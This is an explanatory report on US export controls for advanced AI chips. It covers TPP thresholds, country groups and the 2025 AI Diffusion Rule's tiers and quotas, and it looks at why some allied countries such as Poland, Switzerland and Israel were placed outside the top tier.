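# Allied Access to AI Chips: Tiered Rules for Trusted Partners or Case-by-Case Negotiation

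## Why does the United States decide which countries get AI chips?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and the United States controls their export, even when a factory in Taiwan makes the chips and ships them directly to a buyer in a third country. A government in Europe, Asia or the Gulf that wants a large AI data center therefore depends on U.S. permission, even where a published rule grants it without an application.

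Washington can set conditions in advance and let every country or company that meets them buy AI chips, or it can negotiate quantity and terms with each one separately. It has tried both approaches with its allies and partners since January 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It sets out its requirements in the Export Administration Regulations.

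### What the chips do, and why buyers want so many

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. A new model produces nonsense until developers train it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes training as a process in which developers feed the model large amounts of data, score its outputs and adjust the numbers inside it, called model weights, until the outputs improve. The operations are mostly multiplication and addition, and an accelerator is useful because it does a great many of them at once.

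Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator that went on sale in 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 would need 47 days, or about four months at a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they normally sit in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links. Developers need more chips to run the finished model for users.

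This demand for hardware makes export controls look practical. A cluster of 25,000 accelerators is heavy, expensive and easy to count, while anyone can copy model weights in seconds. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade, and it concluded that controls on chips and on the weights of the most advanced models could effectively regulate how AI spreads.

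### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it (Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page lists the process as "TSMC 4N"). An H100 can go from Taiwan to Japan without entering the United States. The United States has jurisdiction over that sale under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export regulations to certain foreign goods because they were made with American technology.

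The version for AI chips has two parts, one about the product and one about where it is going. On the product side, the chip must be powerful enough to fall in a controlled category, and it must have the right sort of American ancestry. A table that BIS published in August 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), gives two routes to that ancestry:

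- The chip is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to US regulations. Chip-design software is the obvious case.
- The chip comes from a plant that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or in which a major component is. A major component means equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

The second route applies very broadly because every factory that makes chips of this class, including TSMC's, uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials.

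The other part of the rule concerns the chip's destination. In August 2024 the rule applied when the seller knew that the chip was going to a listed country, or into equipment for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever that company operated. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to all destinations worldwide. It has since rescinded most of the regulation that made this change but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

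When a chip is "subject to" US regulations, the United States claims the authority to require a license for its sale, now or later, though not every sale needs one. It claims the same authority over resale from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") and transfers within a country. Foreign manufacturers comply largely because BIS can put a company on its Entity List, after which American suppliers need a license to sell to it.

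### Licenses, exceptions and country groups

An export license is government permission for a particular export. Where the regulations require one, the seller applies, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The regulations usually state the standard for that review in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant should expect approval unless the agencies find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect refusal unless it can show a reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption.

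Whether BIS leans toward approving or denying licenses matters, and that can change while the license requirement stays the same. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters qualify for this review only if they can certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that a third party in the United States has tested the chips, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

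A license exception is a published rule that lets exporters ship without applying for a license if the export meets certain conditions. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in 2023, which covers some less powerful data-center chips and some powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Exporters using it for sales to China must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection, but sales to many other destinations require no notice.

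What a given buyer needs depends on country groups, the lists into which the regulations sort the world. These five matter for AI chips:

| Group | Basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close allies and partners, with the widest use of license exceptions | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom |
| A:6 | Partners with narrower use of exceptions | Israel, Taiwan |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia |
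| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Iran |

A country can be in several groups at once. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6. The 2023 chip rule exempted it, along with any other listed country that also appears in A:5 or A:6. Some of the later trouble arose because BIS drew up these lists for older concerns, such as missiles and conventional arms, rather than to sort countries by how safely they would handle a data center full of accelerators.

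### Measuring computing power

The regulations need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. The first version, in October 2022, multiplied trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. Companies complained that "operations" had no agreed definition in the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepted the complaint and replaced the measure with total processing performance, or TPP, which keeps the same idea but specifies the calculation:

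TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and, as NVIDIA explains elsewhere, doubles the standard rate. TPP excludes sparsity, so it uses half the advertised figure, or 1,979. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.

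The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by quoting a chip's speed at a different bit length. A chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for both. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 times 16 is again about 15,800.

A chip falls in the top controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in this category if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Law firm Cleary Gottlieb sets out both thresholds in *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The density test stops designers from avoiding the controls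 by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones that are each below the 4,800 threshold.

Regulators also add up TPP across a data center and use the total to describe whole orders. The cluster of 25,000 H100s comes to about 396 million TPP. The measure is crude because it counts peak arithmetic and ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. According to the reference notes of the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood, the H200 is the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. The two therefore have the same TPP, even though the H200 is better for many jobs.

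### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

The controls began with China in October 2022, when BIS required licenses to export advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment there. It argued that the Chinese military would use AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems, and that the state would use it for surveillance. Sales to the rest of the world continued much as before.

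A year later, BIS widened the controls in three ways to close loopholes, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg called them in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). First, it covered more chips, because those just under the 2022 limits had turned out to be good enough for training advanced AI. Second, it extended the license requirement from China and Macau to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. This brought the Gulf states under the chip controls because they were on a missile-technology list. Third, it required a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy freely through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

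Under the rule that took effect in November 2023, an Emirati company applied for a license with a presumption of approval, and a buyer in China with a presumption of denial. A British or Japanese company needed no license unless it had a Chinese parent. The United States therefore already had a tiered system for AI chips, though not by that name, and most allies were in a tier that needed no license.

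In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the parent-company test still applied. Exporters had begun to wonder whether it did after a later regulation moved the test to another part of the rulebook and BIS then declined to enforce that regulation. The test covered only purchases, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned, a practice known as remote access.

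The 2023 rule includes a commenter's warning to BIS that the United States would struggle to keep a large lead if it acted alone, alienated its trading partners and stopped companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. BIS replied that it would review the controls regularly and was already drawing on talks with allies, but it did not offer allies a say in the rules.

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers. Exporters to countries that now needed licenses could ship to a company BIS had approved in advance, called a validated end user, without a separate license for each order. The older program covered, for example, the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. The data-center version excluded D:5 countries and required much more of applicants than the older one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated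 End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. Applicants had to be ready to provide lists of current and potential customers, plans for physical and network security, and details of their suppliers. They might also have to accept on-site inspections by US officials. Once approved, they had to report to BIS twice a year on their chip inventory, how they were using it and for whom.

The company's own government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and assure them that the technology would be safe and secure. A company with perfect physical security and clean accounts could therefore still fail to qualify if its government would not give those assurances or if US officials did not believe them.

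### Two ways to give an ally access

In tiered access, the United States sorts countries, companies or orders into classes by published criteria and sets terms for each class. The version that most concerns allies is the trusted-partner model, where states or companies that meet set conditions get chips on standing, favorable terms. The alternative is case-by-case negotiation, in which Washington settles quantity, price and conditions separately with each government or buyer. This differs from the "case-by-case review" of a license application, in which an official may simply apply published standards. A negotiator can ask for things that no regulation mentions, such as investment in the United States.

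Supporters of the trusted-partner model often say that allies should have access "by right", meaning that access follows from a country's legal status or from published criteria, with no new decision on each purchase. This right is weaker than it sounds, because an ally that buys chips without a license does so under an American regulation that BIS can amend, sometimes with effect from the day of publication. A treaty could give allies a firmer right, but none of the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 rested on one.

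Under the Export Control Reform Act, as BIS quotes it, export rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", which favors published tiers. They should also have "the flexibility to be adapted", which gives officials some justification for not committing to fixed tiers.

Every regime so far has mixed published rules with case-by-case negotiation. The data-center program of 2024 gave standing access under published criteria, but only after a government had negotiated its assurances. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put nearly the whole world into published tiers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. In November 2026, BIS replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under that rule, a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil generally needs a license, but a company there with an American parent can receive the same chips without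 one if the exporter reports the sale.

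## How did the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 ration chips?

The AI Diffusion Rule set out in one published document how many AI chips almost every country could buy. BIS issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. But BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports, so exporters never had to meet that deadline and the quotas never blocked a sale.

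US officials turned to quotas after finding that case-by-case negotiation could be slow. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, obtained Nvidia chips only after months of negotiations. It had to divest from Chinese firms, remove technology made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and take Microsoft as a partner. According to Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, the Biden administration considered the deal an important achievement, but repeating the process country by country seemed far too cumbersome. The rule was meant to replace much of the bargaining with standard terms.

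### A license requirement for the whole world

The rule required anyone exporting a chip in the top controlled category, 3A090.a, or a computer containing one, to get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whatever the destination. BIS said a worldwide requirement would let it examine any sale with a high risk of diversion and see where the chips were and who was using them. It made exceptions for sales it did not need to examine. These exceptions depended mainly on which of three groups the buyer's country belonged to. Commentators soon called the groups tiers 1, 2 and 3.

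| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | No license if the buyer signs a certification |
| Middle | All other countries, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Small orders without a license, ordinary licenses up to a national quota, and larger amounts for approved companies |
| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries (group D:5) and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

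The requirement covered only the chips that BIS already restricted most tightly for China, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes, so a middle-group country could buy weaker data-center chips such as Nvidia's H20 without using any of its quota. BIS also had an exception for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, mostly graphics cards for gaming and workstations, and it extended this exception to every country outside the bottom group.

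To protect the supply chain, another exception let private companies outside the bottom group receive advanced chips without a license to develop, build or store products containing them. A company qualified only if it had no parent company in the bottom group and did not use the chips to train AI. A factory in Mexico that assembles servers could therefore handle hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year without any of them counting against Mexico's quota. The factory would have to record how many chips came in and went out.

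### The 18 allies

The top group had 18 members besides the United States. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for choosing the countries on its list. The government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A government can offer evidence on the first criterion, such as its export-control laws and enforcement record. It is much less clear what evidence would settle the second, which concerns what firms are likely to do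 with AI in the future. BIS published the criteria and the list, but it did not publish an assessment of any country against the criteria or describe how other countries could apply to join.

A buyer in one of these countries did not need a license, but it did have to sign a certification before its first shipment. In it the buyer agreed to three restrictions, which applied unless BIS gave permission:

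- It would not pass the chips to any use or user that US export rules prohibit.
- It would not rent out the chips for training a controlled AI model to a company located outside the top group, or with its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- It would not resell or transfer the chips to such a company.

The rule created a new category, the "controlled AI model", and introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose developers published the weights and models less capable than the best model with published weights. According to Winter-Levy, no existing model met the threshold when the rule came out.

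One certification covered all of a buyer's later purchases. The seller had to send a copy to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. For most buyers in Japan or Germany, the new rule would have meant a signature and a written notice with each shipment.

A buyer in an allied country got the top group's access to chips only if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in that group. A data center in Ireland with an Indian parent, which had needed no license under the 2023 rule, now needed one for any purchase too large for the small-order exception. BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval. Without this test, a company from a middle-group country could have opened a subsidiary in Dublin and bought unlimited chips without a license.

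### Small orders and national quotas

A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. BIS described the amount as well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would indeed take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations.

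BIS tried to stop buyers from accumulating a large cluster through many small orders. The limit applied to a buyer's combined purchases from all sellers, and BIS counted the ultimate parent as the buyer, so a conglomerate could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. It also had to give BIS a copy of the buyer's certification and advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

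This loosened the rules for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where even small purchases had needed a license since 2023. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) therefore expected some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit from the rule.

Larger orders needed an ordinary license and were subject to a quota. Each middle-group country, whether India or Singapore, had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, which CSIS estimated would cost roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval until a country's licenses added up to its allocation, and after that it would refuse. It did not count chips that arrived before 2025, and it promised to subtract chips from the total when they broke, moved elsewhere or changed owners.

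The rule did not say who within a country should have priority, so the quota would have gone to whichever buyers got their licenses first. Applicants had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and licenses usually lasted one year, which made it harder to reserve a share for a project that might never happen. BIS started counting against the quotas on the day it issued the rule and posted a running total for each country on its website.

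Because BIS wrote the quota in TPP, the number of chips it allowed depended on the chip model. CSIS calculated that a quota equal to 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,200 GB300s. It described the quota as shrinking, which is a little misleading because the total TPP would stay the same. The country's position would weaken relative to developers elsewhere, who could replace old chips with faster ones without any limit on total TPP.

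Even the country quotas, the most numerically precise part of the rule, left room for negotiation. Washington could raise a country's quota by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), if its government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. The White House described a broader bargain, in which the partner would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The rule's list of countries that had given satisfactory assurances was empty on the day of publication.

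### National validated end users

The national quota limited the chips that companies in a country could buy without special approval, not the total that could enter the country. The special approval was the validated end user status of 2024, which the new rule divided into a national and a universal version. Purchases by companies with either version did not count against the quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a "company ABC". Chips that ABC buys under ordinary licenses count against its host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes a national validated end user, it has its own allocation, and new chips count against that instead.

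A company from anywhere outside the bottom group could apply for national status, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. In each country it could install chips up to the following ceilings, which are running totals, not new amounts for each quarter.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
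| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling. A country with three of them could therefore have had 960,000 H100s in 2027 without using any of its national quota.

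In return, both national and universal validated end users had to run data centers that met FedRAMP High, the standard US agencies use for cloud services that hold their most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers and that it had no ties to the Chinese military. A national applicant also had to explain how it would verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the data center and secure servers nearby.

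It is unclear how much national status depended on diplomacy. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the U.S. and foreign governments might exchange assurances before it approved a company. In another, it required an arrangement between the governments for companies outside the top group to be eligible, and said it could revoke a company's status if either government withdrew. Under the second passage, an Indian company could meet every technical requirement and still be ineligible because its government had not reached an agreement with Washington.

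### A US cloud company with a million H100s

Universal status was for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the top group, such as Microsoft or Amazon. One approval covered data centers everywhere outside the bottom group. BIS intended to decide complete applications within 30 days, and the company then had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* points out, there was no limit on how many chips such a company could own. BIS restricted where it put them, by share of the total computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

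- No more than 50 percent could be outside the United States. This applied only to US companies.
- No more than 25 percent could be outside the top group.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside the top group.

A US cloud company that owns a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 of the rest in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four middle-group countries to use the full 250,000. For example, it could have 250,000 split between Japan and Germany, 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and Brazil, and 40,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

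If the company then wants 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, it must own at least 1.43 million altogether, because no more than 7 percent of its total can be there. It has to buy about 430,000 more chips to add 30,000 in Malaysia, and at least 214,000 of the new chips have to go to the United States if it had only 500,000 there before. BIS thus tied the growth of American cloud companies abroad to their growth at home.

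The 50 and 25 percent limits would have required little rearrangement across the industry. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity was already in the United States and more than three-quarters in the top group. The 7 percent limit was a bigger problem for companies that had concentrated on one country. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to put the company over that limit.

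An American company without universal status could still apply for national status in Malaysia or buy chips there under ordinary licenses. Purchases under ordinary licenses would count against Malaysia's cap of 50,000 chips.

### A middle-group government that wants 120,000 H100s

A government planning a national AI program might want 120,000 H100s. That is close to the capacity operating across Europe at the start of 2026, which RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts at about 123,000 H100-equivalents.

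Ordinary licenses would not supply enough chips for the government's program. The national quota provides 50,000, or 100,000 if Washington accepts the government's assurances and grants the full increase, and the government has to share that with every other buyer in the country that lacks validated status. The small-order exception adds 1,700 a year, or 5,100 over three years. Even if nobody else in the country bought chips under license, the program would be about 15,000 short at the end of 2027.

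The government could instead have a domestic data-center company apply for national status. This company could install 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and the other 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026, when its ceiling reached 120,000. Any firm it hired to operate the chips would also need national status. Two approved companies could in theory reach 120,000 sooner, because each could have 60,000 installed in the second quarter of 2025.

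The government could instead invite American cloud companies to build data centers. A company with a million H100s could bring 70,000 of them, so two companies of that size would be more than enough, without using any of the national quota. But the government would be renting time on machines owned by foreign companies, which would decide whom to serve within conditions set by BIS. The companies could not let the government train a controlled model on the chips without American permission.

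The published terms give precise numbers but leave this government unsure how many chips it can get. It can expect licenses for the first 50,000, although other buyers may use up that allotment. Getting more depends either on talks with Washington or on an American company choosing to invest in the country. An allied government, by contrast, could order all 120,000 if the buyer signed a certification.

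### Why the company ceilings were 12 months behind

BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models over the next three years. It then set the national ceilings "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind that estimate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that the danger from theft or diversion was greatest with the largest and newest models, and that some risk remained even when the buyer was trustworthy and the country was an ally. A delay would give officials and developers time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world. But BIS also thought that foreign companies would find beneficial uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that they needed large numbers of chips to do so. As a compromise, it set a ceiling that rose every few months but stayed somewhat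 behind the leaders. BIS published the ceiling three years ahead, hoping this would let companies plan. It did not explain why it chose a 12-month delay rather than 6 or 24.

The ceilings rose at a realistic speed through the start of 2027, increasing eightfold in two years, or doubling every eight months. Using data on 500 systems, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 AI chips. If each counts as one H100, a national validated end user could have matched Colossus in the third quarter of 2026, about 16 months later. This is only a rough check, because BIS based its delay on the clusters it expected developers to need, not on any particular machine. Still, it suggests that the delay was at least as long as BIS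 intended.

The delay would have grown during 2027, when the ceiling stayed at 320,000 H100s all year. A 12-month delay in January would have grown to nearly two years by December. BIS planned to review the allocations annually but had not committed to any figure for 2028.

The ceilings also relied on developers training each model in one place, or at least in one country. A company with national status in four countries could have had four times as many chips as it was allowed in one, and BIS accepted this because it was trying to limit the size of a single cluster. Techniques for training one model across several sites weaken that reasoning, because they could have let a company combine its allowances from different countries. RAND discusses these techniques as a way for Europe to combine clusters that are each too small for frontier work.

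The chip quotas alone would not have kept the middle group from training models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The 50,000 H100s in an ordinary national quota, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could perform that many operations in about two months. BIS addressed this partly by barring validated end users from training a controlled model outside the top group without its permission. But models with published weights were not controlled. CSIS thought this would give developers in the middle group a reason to release their models openly, and that China, as the most prolific contributor of open models, might gain influence as a result.

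## Which allies were left out of the top group, and why was the rule dropped?

The top group left out 17 of the European Union's 27 member states, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). As Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) point out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the 17 included every country that had joined the EU since 2004: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. All 17 were in the middle group, along with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore.

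Neither military alliances nor the older country groups explain which countries BIS put in the top group. Ireland was in the top group although it is not in NATO, while Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members, were in the middle group. Poland, Switzerland and India were all left out of the top group despite being in A:5, the list of close allies and partners. Taiwan was included even though it was only in A:6.

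### A line through the single market

Goods normally move freely between EU countries, and a company based in one can set up in any other. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company would have had to promise not to resell its chips to a Polish one, and a Polish company building a data center in Germany would have needed a license for any large order.

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that unlimited sales to the whole EU were in America's economic and security interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". It did not argue that all 27 members protected technology equally well. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs,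 warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market.

The Commission also had to keep EU governments united. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) reported in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that in February 2025 the Commission was collecting comments for a single EU response and asking governments to tell it about their own talks with Washington. The list named individual countries, so each government had a reason to seek its own promotion. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, said in March that he saw a "big chance" of Poland moving up.

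### What might each country have done wrong?

BIS had two criteria, preventing diversion and having the right AI "ecosystem", but it did not publicly say which of them any excluded country had failed.

Poland's embassy asked for the reasons for the classification, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said that Washington had not informed Poland beforehand. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025) records that the American ambassador met a deputy foreign minister the same day and that the US side promised further consultations. Standerski later said that the Biden administration had been unable to give a specific reason.

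Unnamed sources speculated to Digitimes that the excluded EU members were left out because some of their leaders were pro-Russian, or because the countries were close enough to non-allied states to serve as intermediaries. The first explanation might fit Hungary or Slovakia, but it fits Poland and Estonia poorly. The second doesn't explain why Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, was in the top group. Neither explains the exclusion of Portugal, whose only land border is with Spain.

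The diversion criterion is also hard to apply inside the EU, because all members share one regulation on exports of sensitive civilian technology. National authorities license the exports and enforce the regulation, so BIS may have had evidence that some did this badly, but it published none.

Swiss officials were just as puzzled. Swissinfo's *US restricts Switzerland’s access to AI chips* noted that the Commerce Department's document contained no statements on individual excluded countries. Economics minister Guy Parmelin wondered aloud whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. He also argued that research at the university ETH Zurich, which relies heavily on Nvidia chips, produces innovations that matter to the United States. Although the tiers were published rules, by April the Swiss government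 had hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to help it negotiate full access, Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports. The contract reportedly also covered lobbying against US tariffs.

Of the excluded partners, Israel is the one whose exclusion has the most plausible explanation. It had agreed with Washington to consider ways of stopping technology leaks, in return for a strategic technology forum, but the process needed legislation and stalled when the Israeli government fell, according to Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*. The economy ministry came close to conceding the point when it said it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". This suggests that Israel was left out under the diversion criterion, although the Israeli press inferred that link and BIS did not confirm it. Prime Minister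 Benjamin Netanyahu raised the matter with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February 2025 and came away optimistic. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* was more doubtful and expected Washington to demand something in return. Meanwhile the Israeli defense establishment brought forward its chip purchases, as Elad Dvir, the head of the defense ministry's AI branch, told a parliamentary committee.

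Globes later generalized from Israel's case. Its article *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* said the middle-group countries all left exports to China unregulated and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. This does not explain the grouping in general, because Poland, in the middle group, regulates such exports under EU law, and Germany, in the top group, let the Chinese shipping company COSCO buy a stake in a Hamburg port terminal in 2023.

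An unnamed Indian official called the country's exclusion "not an immediate crisis" and said India would raise it through an existing technology dialogue with Washington, according to Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*. BIS gave no reason for excluding India either, and neither criterion obviously explains it. India has since joined the US-led technology partnership Pax Silica, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026).

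The most likely concern about Singapore was diversion. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS added a license requirement for the country in November 2026, citing diversion risk. A different administration made that decision almost two years later, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials thought in January 2025.

### Lost sales, paperwork and Chinese suppliers

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and accused the government of restricting "mainstream computing applications". That accusation was exaggerated, since the rule exempted small orders and most gaming cards. Nvidia's objection was stronger for large data centers, which were the fastest-growing part of its business.

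The companies' public statements gave few figures for lost sales. Globes reported that Nvidia's share price fell 11 percent in the week before the rule came out, while a fund that tracks the chip industry fell 5 percent. Investors were evidently worried, but one week's share prices are not enough to estimate how many chip sales Nvidia would have lost.

As a rough check, the 17 excluded EU members had a combined default allocation of 850,000 H100s through 2027, nearly seven times the capacity operating across all of Europe at the start of 2026. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025), Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10 percent of its limit and that the quota would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next. If Poland had started with 5,000 chips and doubled its stock every year, it would have had 40,000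 at the end of 2027, still under the limit of 50,000.

Standerski nevertheless called the limit a long-term problem, which was reasonable because one big project can need more AI chips than a country has installed in total. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One in Poland would have needed twice the national quota, so it would have depended on either a diplomatic agreement with Washington or American approval of the operator.

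BIS's answer was that the quotas were meant partly to encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) pointed out that an approved Indian company could go well past the national quota. On this view, the quota was a default for buyers who had not yet shown that they could protect a large cluster. But an unapproved buyer in Ireland faced no quota, and BIS never explained why such a buyer was safer than one in Portugal.

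The companies' most serious warning was about China. Ken Glueck, an Oracle vice president, wrote that the United States was probably "handing most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, quoted in Globes' *Microsoft* (2025), argued that second-tier countries would lose confidence in American supply and look elsewhere, and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

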